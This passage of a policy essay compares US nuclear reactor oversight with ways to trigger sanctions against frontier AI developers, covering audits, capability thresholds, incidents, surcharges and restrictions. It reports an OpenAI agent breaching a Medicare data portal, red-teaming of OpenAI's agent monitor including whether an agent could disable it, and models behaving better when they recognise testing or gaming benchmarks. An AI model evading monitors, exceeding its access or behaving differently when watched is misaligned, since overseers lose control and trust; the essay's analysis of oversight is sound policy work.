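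The same company chose differently at Pilgrim, its plant in Massachusetts. The NRC moved Pilgrim to Column 4 in September 2015, and the next month Entergy announced that it would close the plant, mainly because of low electricity prices and rising costs. Pilgrim had to sell its power at market prices, while Arkansas Nuclear One belonged to a regulated utility with a more secure income. A mandatory remediation plan can therefore end in exclusion if the business is already weak, although in this case the owner closed the plant without an official having to order it.

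### Disputed colors and late warnings

Critics argue that operators can negotiate findings downward. In the generator example, if the operator persuades the NRC that the generator had been broken for 30 days instead of 73, the estimated increase in risk drops from 20 in a million to about 8. The finding then changes from Yellow to White, which puts the operator in Column 2 instead of Column 3. The operator could also argue that its staff would have restored power in time. These arguments are reasonable, but the operator knows its plant better than the NRC does and has far more at stake.

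The NRC says that it needs the operator's information to assess the risk accurately, and that its own staff make the final decision. A preliminary color can be too severe, but bargaining before the color is final can weaken a sanction that would otherwise be automatic, much as optimistic loan valuations kept failing banks out of the lower capital categories.

The evidence that the matrix catches decline early is mixed. It missed Davis-Besse completely. A 2006 GAO review counted more than 4,000 findings over about five years, roughly 97 percent of them Green. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, by the NRC's senior staff official (Gavrilas 2025), covers the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent of these came from visible failures, inspections that followed an event, or sample checks by the inspectors stationed at the plant. The rest came from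 planned inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

By that breakdown, routine engineering inspections produced none of the serious findings in ten years. They may still have caught small faults before they grew, or kept operators careful, but a count of serious findings cannot measure either effect.

### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law directed the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The commission approved the main changes to the Action Matrix in January 2026, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026).

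Three White inputs in the same area of performance used to move a plant to Column 3, but now no number of White inputs will. White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer count toward any column, though inspectors still check the corrections. Gavrilas estimates that operators identified about 20 percent of past White findings. Not counting these findings should encourage operators to keep looking for problems, but the NRC must now decide who found each one, which gives operators another point to negotiate.

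The staff justified the first change by noting that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. Commissioner Crowell drew the opposite conclusion, writing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the program "may be working as intended", since operators might be taking care to avoid the threshold. The record is not enough to tell who is right, but the change does remove some marginal deterrence, because an operator with two White findings used to risk a worse column if it received a third and now risks only more of the same inspection.

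In March the commission also cut routine inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction at 38 percent of baseline hours, including changes from 2025 and others proposed for security. The commission cut engineering inspections by nearly 80 percent, from 280 hours a year to an average of about 58. The staff had proposed 175 hours a year, but the commission decided to hold the 175-hour inspection only once every three years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In April the commissioners decided that plants will run their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

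The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to the industry's improved performance. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 for 2025 and the other five in Column 2. But operators achieved this strong record under the older, heavier inspections. Fewer inspections also mean fewer findings, so plants could look better on the matrix without becoming safer.

The commission has kept some protection against this. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) requires a study of the combined effects within two years of the agency's other new rules becoming final, and allows the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated those combined effects before making the changes.

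### How far AI developers resemble reactor operators

Leading AI developers, like reactor operators, are a small group of firms whose worst accidents could cause more damage than they can pay for. In both industries, one firm's accident could turn the public against all of them, so rivals have a reason to watch each other. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and nothing physical prevents an AI authority from placing staff inside a developer.

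Sanctions are harder to apply to AI than to reactors. The NRC can estimate how much a broken generator raises the risk of an accident because engineers have decades of data on how reactor parts fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody can yet calculate how much a skipped safety test raises the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so a color rating for that breach would depend far more on judgment, and a developer could dispute it more easily.

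A single reactor is also about 1 percent of the fleet, and other power plants can usually replace its output. Three providers account for most deployments of AI models, so ordering one of them to stop would disrupt many more customers than shutting down a reactor. The insurance would also be harder to fund with so few developers, since five of them would have to pledge $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that operators pledge for 95 reactors.

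Shutting down a reactor removes most of the danger, although its fuel still needs cooling. But stolen or published copies of an AI model remain available after the developer's service is shut down. Reactors also change slowly enough that a regulator can take two years to move a plant into Column 4. In that time, an AI developer could go through several replacements for the model that caused the accident, and inspectors would be examining a system that was no longer in use.

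## What could trigger sanctions against an AI developer

A bank supervisor can divide a bank's capital by its assets and look up its category in a table, but AI safety has no comparable number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies publish benchmark scores, but training may have taught the models to game the benchmarks. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but was giving her own views.

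An authority would mostly have written arguments rather than a ratio. Anthropic, for example, publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR was persuaded partly by its own later tests of the model.

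Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

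Suppose these reviews had decided whether Anthropic kept its place in a public backstop. Anthropic would have passed both times if the condition was that the risk be low, but failed both times if the condition was that the developer show the risk to be low. By contrast, a bank with a leverage ratio of 3.6 percent is undercapitalized under any reading of the rules.

### What a good trigger needs

Four properties matter most in a trigger. It should be measurable, so that two officials with the same facts agree on whether it has been met. It should occur early enough for a sanction to prevent the harm. It should also be hard for the developer to manipulate and possible for someone else to check.

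Bank capital meets the first of these needs much better than the second and third, and its alternatives also have weaknesses. Four candidate triggers for AI involve similar compromises.

| Trigger | Measurable? | Before the harm? | Hard to manipulate? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed audit or late report | Yes | Often | Partly, since a developer can file on time and say little | Yes, once they know a report was due |
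| Failed security or safeguard test | Mostly | Yes | Only if the developer cannot choose or repeat the test | Yes, with deep access |
| Capability threshold crossed without the promised safeguards | Partly | Yes | Only if someone else controls the threshold | Rarely without confidential data |
| Incident | Partly, since severity is open to dispute | Only before a larger one | Not if the developer is the only witness | Often, if there is an outside victim |

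### Missed audits and late reports

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

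A backstop could require developers to report any such breach within 15 days, and officials could check compliance from the dates alone. Even if this one happened on June 30 and the government heard about it on September 1, the notice would have been 48 days late.

It is hard to decide when the deadline for reporting a breach should start to run. If it runs from the day of the breach, a developer that takes a month to discover a well-hidden breach could miss the deadline before it knows there is anything to report. But a deadline that runs from discovery may never require a report from a developer that monitors its agents poorly. The rule could start the deadline when the developer knew of the breach, or would have known if it had run the monitoring it promised. That closes the loophole, but officials would then have to judge what the monitoring should have caught.

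Procedural triggers also produce false alarms, because some errors matter little. METR found that Anthropic, in its February risk report, had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR considered the error significant, partly because the sample was too small, but it would be a poor reason to restrict a model. A modest daily charge for late or inaccurate reports would suit this kind of breach.

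A more serious problem is that a developer can file every report on time and still be dangerous. Both of the Anthropic reports that METR found inadequate would have satisfied a duty to publish a report. FEMA has the same problem with communities that adopt a flood ordinance and then ignore it.

### Failed tests of safeguards

For three weeks in July and August 2026, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehavior. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their unusual access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They estimated how much of the agents' work the system covered and assessed whether an agent could disable it. They found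 several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

A surcharge would be fairer if it applied when a developer fails to fix a serious weakness by a deadline or refuses to be tested, rather than whenever testers find a new vulnerability. Skilled testers with access to the code will usually find something, so a surcharge for every discovery would have penalized OpenAI for letting the researchers in, while a developer that refused would have paid nothing. Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI was changing its monitoring system during the exercise, and the researchers assessed only the version in use up to July 21.

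A test with a pass mark would be easier to apply. Suppose a monitor must catch at least 95 of 100 staged attempts to evade it. A monitor that catches 97 percent of attempts in the long run would still fail about 8 percent of the time by chance, and a weak one that catches 90 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time. These error rates may be acceptable if the sanction is a remediation plan. But if the developer can take the test ten times in private and submit its best result, the weak monitor has about a 45 percent chance of passing. The authority therefore has to control who runs the test and count every attempt.

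Even an honestly run test can miss a dangerous model if the model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A lock has the same flaws whether or not it is being inspected, so tests of physical security and software defenses are probably more reliable triggers than tests of a model's intentions.

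### Capability thresholds

Many developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach specified abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, nine of which define capability thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, include the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Nine policies also set conditions for halting a deployment if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

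A sanction would then require finding both that a model has crossed the threshold and that the promised safeguards are missing. Requiring missing safeguards prevents some false alarms, because a developer whose very capable model is strongly safeguarded would not be in breach. Whether a model has crossed the threshold can be hard to establish, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

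In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version that METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

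Days later, Anthropic said in its amended IPO filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

If a deployment restriction had applied at a research speed-up of two, a 1.5 percent difference in the estimate would have decided whether Anthropic faced it. Nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. A graduated scheme could reduce the problem by requiring extra reporting at an estimated speed-up of 1.5 and an outside assessment at 1.8, and by imposing restrictions only at two and only if the safeguards were missing. A small error would then matter less, because the developer would already be under closer inspection as it approached the threshold for restrictions.

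Developers also control their own thresholds. According to its August report, Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that its latest safety policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

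If a developer's own voluntary policy supplies the trigger, the developer can avoid a breach by loosening the policy first, though it may also have good reasons to revise the policy as it learns more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which makes broken promises easier to punish but gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Each year's backstop contract could instead set the thresholds and require the authority's consent to relax them. The contract could also adopt a rule from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

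The most serious failure would be for a trigger to miss a model because its developer underestimated the model's capabilities. Only seven of the 12 policies that METR compared commit developers to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and developers would have less reason to try hard at this if crossing a capability threshold brought sanctions.

### Incidents

A real incident is stronger evidence than a failed test, since something has already gone wrong outside the laboratory. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) writes that a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and breached containment, and argues that the gravest AI disasters would involve the same failures. Sanctions triggered by an incident come too late to prevent the harm it caused, but they could come early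 enough to help prevent a larger one.

Outsiders can also investigate an incident. METR's August report on the Hugging Face breach includes an appendix on its methods, and Cotra believes that careful readers can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Most risk reports give readers far less to judge by, although METR did not publish the prompts or code it used.

A simple count of reported incidents would be misleading because it depends on how well each developer monitors its systems. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects and reports 18, while another has 40 and detects and reports eight. If ten reported incidents trigger a surcharge, only the first developer pays, even though it had half as many incidents. The authority would also have to consider severity and the quality of monitoring, which requires the judgment that a count was meant to avoid.

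The harm a breach causes depends partly on luck. The Medicare breach apparently did little direct harm, but a similar failure at another portal might have exposed more sensitive records. A trigger based only on damage would exclude near misses, while one based on every unauthorized entry might lead to a crisis response to a trivial error. The authority could ask for a remediation plan after any unauthorized entry and impose surcharges only if the developer had dropped a promised safeguard. Even then, it would have no trigger to act on before a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by a smaller incident.

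### Why developers may stop reporting

The developer is often the first to know about an incident and may be the only one. Suppose it faces a $200 million surcharge for any serious incident, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will reveal an incident it conceals. Reporting the incident costs $200 million, while concealing it costs an expected $60 million, so the developer can expect to save $140 million by concealing it.

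The authority can encourage developers to report incidents by lowering the penalty for reported incidents, raising the penalty for concealed ones, or making discovery more likely. If a developer would pay $100 million for an incident it reports promptly and $400 million for one it hides, a 30 percent chance of discovery gives concealment an expected cost of $120 million, so reporting is cheaper. At a 20 percent chance, the expected cost of concealment falls to $80 million, and the developer would keep quiet. Protected whistleblowers and outside monitors make discovery more likely, so they matter as much as the size of the discount for reporting.

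Leniency for self-reported incidents also weakens the incentive to prevent them. Admati and colleagues' warning about self-reporting discounts applies most strongly to breaches that a developer chooses to commit. A developer that skips a required safety test to beat a rival should get little credit for confessing after the launch. A discount is less likely to encourage breaches the developer didn't choose, such as an agent unexpectedly breaking into a portal. In that case, the authority can waive most of the surcharge and still insist on a remediation plan. It could also limit the discount for repeated violations, as the nursing home rules do.

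The Trump administration has moved toward leniency. At a White House meeting on November 12, officials from its AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The task force officials argued that the old standards for regulatory action may discourage companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

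The November advice addresses a real problem, but relief would work best if it depended on prompt reporting. Otherwise a developer that reports after three months gets the same protection as one that reports after three days. The reversal within a month makes any promise of relief less reliable, because a developer that reports itself in 2026 has to trust that officials will not change their minds in 2027. A statute would protect it better than advice from a closed meeting.

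Reducing liability would not remove the other main reason for secrecy, which is competition. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and on December 4 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

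Anthropic's concern is plausible, since details that speed up a rival could increase the danger. But a sanction has to survive an appeal, and a court could hardly uphold one if the authority had never seen the evidence behind it. The authority would need a legal right to see the full evidence, a duty to keep it confidential, and a duty to publish a summary of its reasons.

### Who decides that a developer is in breach

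*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Peter Wills for the research organization GovAI, proposes continuous supervision by public officials. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The supervisors could read internal documents, watch meetings and question employees at every level. They might begin with informal advice and go on to delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

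Year-round supervision would help most with the breaches hardest to define in advance. A supervisor who follows a developer all year can learn about models that the company uses internally but has not released, which a test before each public launch would miss. Wills also thinks developers would cooperate because openness could earn them lighter oversight. The supervisor's own findings would raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, even if the developer reported nothing.

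The effect on q, the chance that detection leads to a penalty, is less encouraging. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had access and discretion, but nobody enforced their findings. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the industry can offer them much higher salaries, and that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. His article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* supports supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets that test, but fixed triggers could still be used for the simpler breaches.

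Supervisors with access to developers' secrets would also attract hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. A government agency holding every leading developer's secrets would be a more attractive target than METR.

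With licensed private verifiers, specialists would do the technical work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot program that may approve up to five such organizations. Verifiers could compete for scarce experts more easily than an agency with government pay scales, and they might keep their methods more current.

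Weil objects that the developer would normally choose and pay its verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, when the issuers of securities could shop for a favorable rating. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but it would need enough expertise to tell leniency from honest disagreement, and its lack of expertise was the reason for relying on verifiers. The authority could weaken the conflict by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on all developers, though it would still need some experts of its own.

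METR's work with Anthropic is an early version of outside verification, without a license or legal powers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get employee-like access, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

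METR's record is better than this criticism suggests, since it has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not redact any of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions. But none of these reviews could lead to a surcharge. If they could, a company might give less access, so a verifier under a backstop would need a legal right of access.

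Weil would have insurers assess the risk. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose money on claims. Insurers could hire the same experts a verifier would, charge more when a developer was hard to evaluate, and reassess the risk after a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, the files that let others run it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, and neither task requires it to judge whether a model is safe.

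This gives the verifier a financial reason to be accurate, but only up to the limit of its policy. If an insurer covers the $400 million of losses above a developer's $100 million retention, it pays the same $400 million whether the total is $500 million or $30 billion. Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect premiums, and proposes adding public oversight of those risks, a duty to disclose risk assessments, and liability for false assessments. He also argues that tighter security and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses, which is probably true of many safeguards but not all.

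An insurer also has a financial interest in whether a breach is found. It may overlook a breach before a loss to keep a valuable client, then search for one after a loss so it can refuse the claim. Its inspections can supply evidence, but the law should prevent its finding of a breach from reducing what victims receive, as the nuclear indemnity does.

Verifiers, insurers and supervisors could share the decision to impose sanctions. A verifier or insurer could certify simple facts, such as a missed deadline or an unrepaired weakness, and the statute could then impose a surcharge without an official's approval. Supervisors would decide the cases that need judgment, including whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The statute could require them to give written reasons for waiving a penalty and to renew the waiver every 90 days, as bank regulators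 must when they delay closing a critically undercapitalized bank.

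## Surcharges, retentions, deployment restrictions and remediation for AI developers

Suppose a developer pays $200 million a year for public cover, which starts once a loss exceeds the developer's $5 billion retention. The developer has released a model without a safety test that its backstop conditions require, and a verifier has certified the breach. Suppose also that it has the same revenue as Anthropic, which took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), or about $5.65 billion a month.

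| Sanction | Assumption | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium surcharge of 50% | It lasts a year | $100 million |
| Retention doubled to $10 billion | Losses above $5 billion have a 1% yearly chance | At most $50 million a year on average |
| Next flagship model delayed by a month | The model would have raised revenue by 10% | $565 million of revenue |
| Remediation plan | 100 engineers work on it for six months, at $1 million a year each | $50 million |

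The surcharge equals about 13 hours of revenue. The cost of the delay is the least certain of the four. A full month's revenue would be ten times the amount in the table, but the developer would keep selling its older models and save the cost of running the new one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's adjusted operating margin at 15 percent. At that margin, the developer would lose about $85 million of profit, which is less than the surcharge. The real loss would probably be larger, because the developer has already paid to train the model, and customers who switch to a rival that month may not come back.

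### Pricing the surcharge

A percentage surcharge is only as accurate as the premium it is based on. The $200 million premium would be fair if the government faced a 1 percent yearly chance of paying an average of $20 billion. If the true chance were 3 percent, the fair premium would be $600 million and a 50 percent surcharge would be $300 million. At 0.1 percent, the fair premium would be $20 million and the surcharge $10 million. The penalty for the same breach could therefore vary thirtyfold depending on whose estimate the authority used.

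The surcharge may also be too small. If skipping the test saved the developer $300 million, as in the earlier example, it would still be $200 million ahead after paying the $100 million surcharge. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although higher usage more than made up for it. A company that can absorb that reduction to keep its customers is unlikely to change its release plans over $100 million.

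The authority could instead publish a fixed charge for each kind of breach. It would need to know roughly how much developers save by breaking each condition, but not the chance of a catastrophe. A $400 million charge for skipping a test would exceed the developer's savings, with some allowance for the chance of avoiding the charge.

But AI companies grow so fast that a tariff fixed in dollars would soon be out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later. A charge equal to 2 percent of quarterly revenue would have risen from $28 million to $339 million over that year. Linking the tariff to the latest quarter's revenue would keep it from becoming too small to matter, as FEMA's $50 surcharge has since 1992.

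### Making sure the developer can pay its retention

Doubling the retention from $5 billion to $10 billion raises what the developer would pay after a catastrophe by up to $5 billion. At a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the increase averages $50 million a year if every such loss reaches at least $10 billion, and less if some are smaller. The developer also gains more from safety, because halving the chance of a catastrophe would save it $25 million a year with the old retention and up to $50 million with the new one.

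In ordinary insurance, a customer who accepts a higher retention pays a lower premium, because the insurer expects to pay less. Here the fair premium would fall by up to $50 million a year, which would cancel the penalty. To make the higher retention a sanction, the authority has to leave the premium at $200 million.

If a developer worth $6 billion had its retention doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion, it could not pay the full amount. The increase would cost it at most another $1 billion, or $10 million a year on average. If public cover began only above $10 billion, victims of a $10 billion loss would go without $4 billion of what they were owed, so they would bear most of a sanction meant for the developer.

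Even a large developer could face this problem. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A catastrophe could cut its revenue just as victims began to file claims.

The authority could therefore require collateral, such as $5 billion of Treasury bills in an account it controls. If the developer could earn 4 percentage points more by investing the money in its own business, the collateral would cost it $200 million a year, whether or not a catastrophe happened. That is four times the expected cost of the higher retention. Collateral protects victims and provides most of the deterrence.

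A smaller developer might be unable to raise $5 billion, especially after news of its breach. The authority could let the developer post the money in installments, or it could pay victims from the first dollar and then recover the retention from the developer, much as the NRC can advance a reactor operator's share. Under the second method, taxpayers rather than victims bear the loss if the developer cannot repay.

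A retention also has no effect if the developer owes no damages. Courts have not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility, according to a researcher whom Eastland quotes. The backstop contract could solve this by requiring the developer to pay the retention whenever its model causes a covered loss, even if no one proves the developer was at fault.

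### Restricting a model without helping the wrong people

A deployment restriction does not depend on a risk estimate or on the developer's finances, and it can be quite mild. An authority could bar the developer from adding customers to the untested model, as Medicare stops paying for new admissions to a failing nursing home. It could also disable one dangerous function, hold back the developer's next model or, in the worst case, recall a model already in use.

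Harsher deployment restrictions hurt businesses that did nothing wrong. Those that built products on the model must replace it at short notice, and many will switch to a rival developer. If the rival is less careful, the restriction could increase the total risk. Before imposing the restriction, the authority should at least check whether the rivals customers are likely to choose meet the same conditions.

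A ban on release may also miss the most dangerous use of a model. The developer can still have it write code and run experiments inside the company, where it may help build a more capable successor. A stolen copy or an escaped agent could also do harm even if the model was never released. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), therefore counts internal use as deployment. A backstop authority could do the same and allow only safety testing inside the company during a restriction. Enforcing this would require inspectors with access to the developer's systems, since outsiders cannot see what a company runs on its own computers.

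The restriction should also exempt outside safety testers. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The government may have good security reasons for such a delay, but cutting off testers after a breach would remove people who could tell the authority whether the developer had corrected the breach.

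### Remediation that someone can test

A remediation plan deals with the cause of the breach. In the example, the developer might have to run the missed test with a verifier present, find out why it released the model without the test, and change its release system so that no employee can launch a model without a recorded pass.

The developer might prefer to document these changes rather than make them. Five compliance officers could spend six months writing policies and training slides for perhaps $2 million, while the engineering work would cost $50 million. If officials accept the documents as proof of remediation, the developer saves $48 million and can release its next model untested too.

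The plan should therefore end with a test that the developer can fail. The verifier could try to push an untested model through the new release system without telling the responsible staff when. If the attempt succeeds, the plan remains unfinished, even if the paperwork is complete. Some commitments are harder to test, such as a promise to improve a company's safety culture, which will always depend on interviews and judgment.

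ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for carrying out its safety framework. It also proposes penalizing knowingly false statements about the automation of AI research, while protecting developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. Both rules would suit remediation plans. A named officer could not easily blame another department for a missed deadline, and engineers could report a failed repair without exposing the company to a new charge for admitting it.

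### US holds on new models in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed a severe deployment restriction that was not part of any insurance program. The Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after the company unveiled them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

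*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one customer, a US legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the order. On June 26, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5, the more powerful model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed offline. OpenAI announced the same day that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that about 20 had approval by then. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

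The episode is evidence that officials will not always avoid a severe penalty. They acted within days against one of the country's leading developers while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But they reversed the decision in less than three weeks, and it had restricted particular models rather than ended a program on which victims depended. Excluding a developer from a backstop would be harder to undo and to justify to the public.

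The cost to Anthropic is hard to see in its accounts. Its revenue rose about 144 percent in the second quarter, even though both models were offline for most of the quarter's last three weeks. The models were too new to have brought in much revenue, and customers could still use older ones. The company told investors that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", whatever their outcome.

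Severe restrictions do not deter breaches if developers cannot tell what conduct will trigger them. A developer gains nothing by being careful if careless developers are no more likely to be restricted. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, examined an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight" as appointees chose which companies got access, one company at a time.

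The administration's later steps made the rules only slightly clearer. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new frontier models, although a White House official denied that it approves private releases. A June executive order had created a voluntary framework under which the government could vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Missing such a deadline would be a much clearer trigger than an official's concern about a model.

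### Fines and orders in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains several of the same sanctions. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before issuing an order, it may open a dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding, which resembles a remediation plan.

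The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. It can do so if the developer breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

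Using the previous year's turnover weakens the penalty for a fast-growing company. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. With the third quarter included, the totals are about $2.6 billion and $33 billion. Three percent of nine-month revenue is therefore about $77 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026. Using full-year turnover would raise both limits, but the maximum fine for a breach in 2026 would still be based on 2025, when the company was much smaller.

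The Act lets the Commission choose among sanctions but does not require it to apply them in sequence. It sets no fixed deadline for moving from a dialogue to an order, or from an order to a fine, so a cautious Commission could keep talking for as long as the law's general limits on delay allow. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, and four months is too short to show how firmly it will use them.

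### Powers proposed in Congress

The three main frontier AI bills and Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, differ in who would test a model and how the government could stop it.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop a model | Weakness as a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | An order blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards for a developer to breach |
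| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refusal of the approval needed before release | Refusal is severe, so officials may hesitate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | An order by the commerce secretary | Most measures start only after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court order, which Commerce must request | The government must prove an imminent catastrophe |

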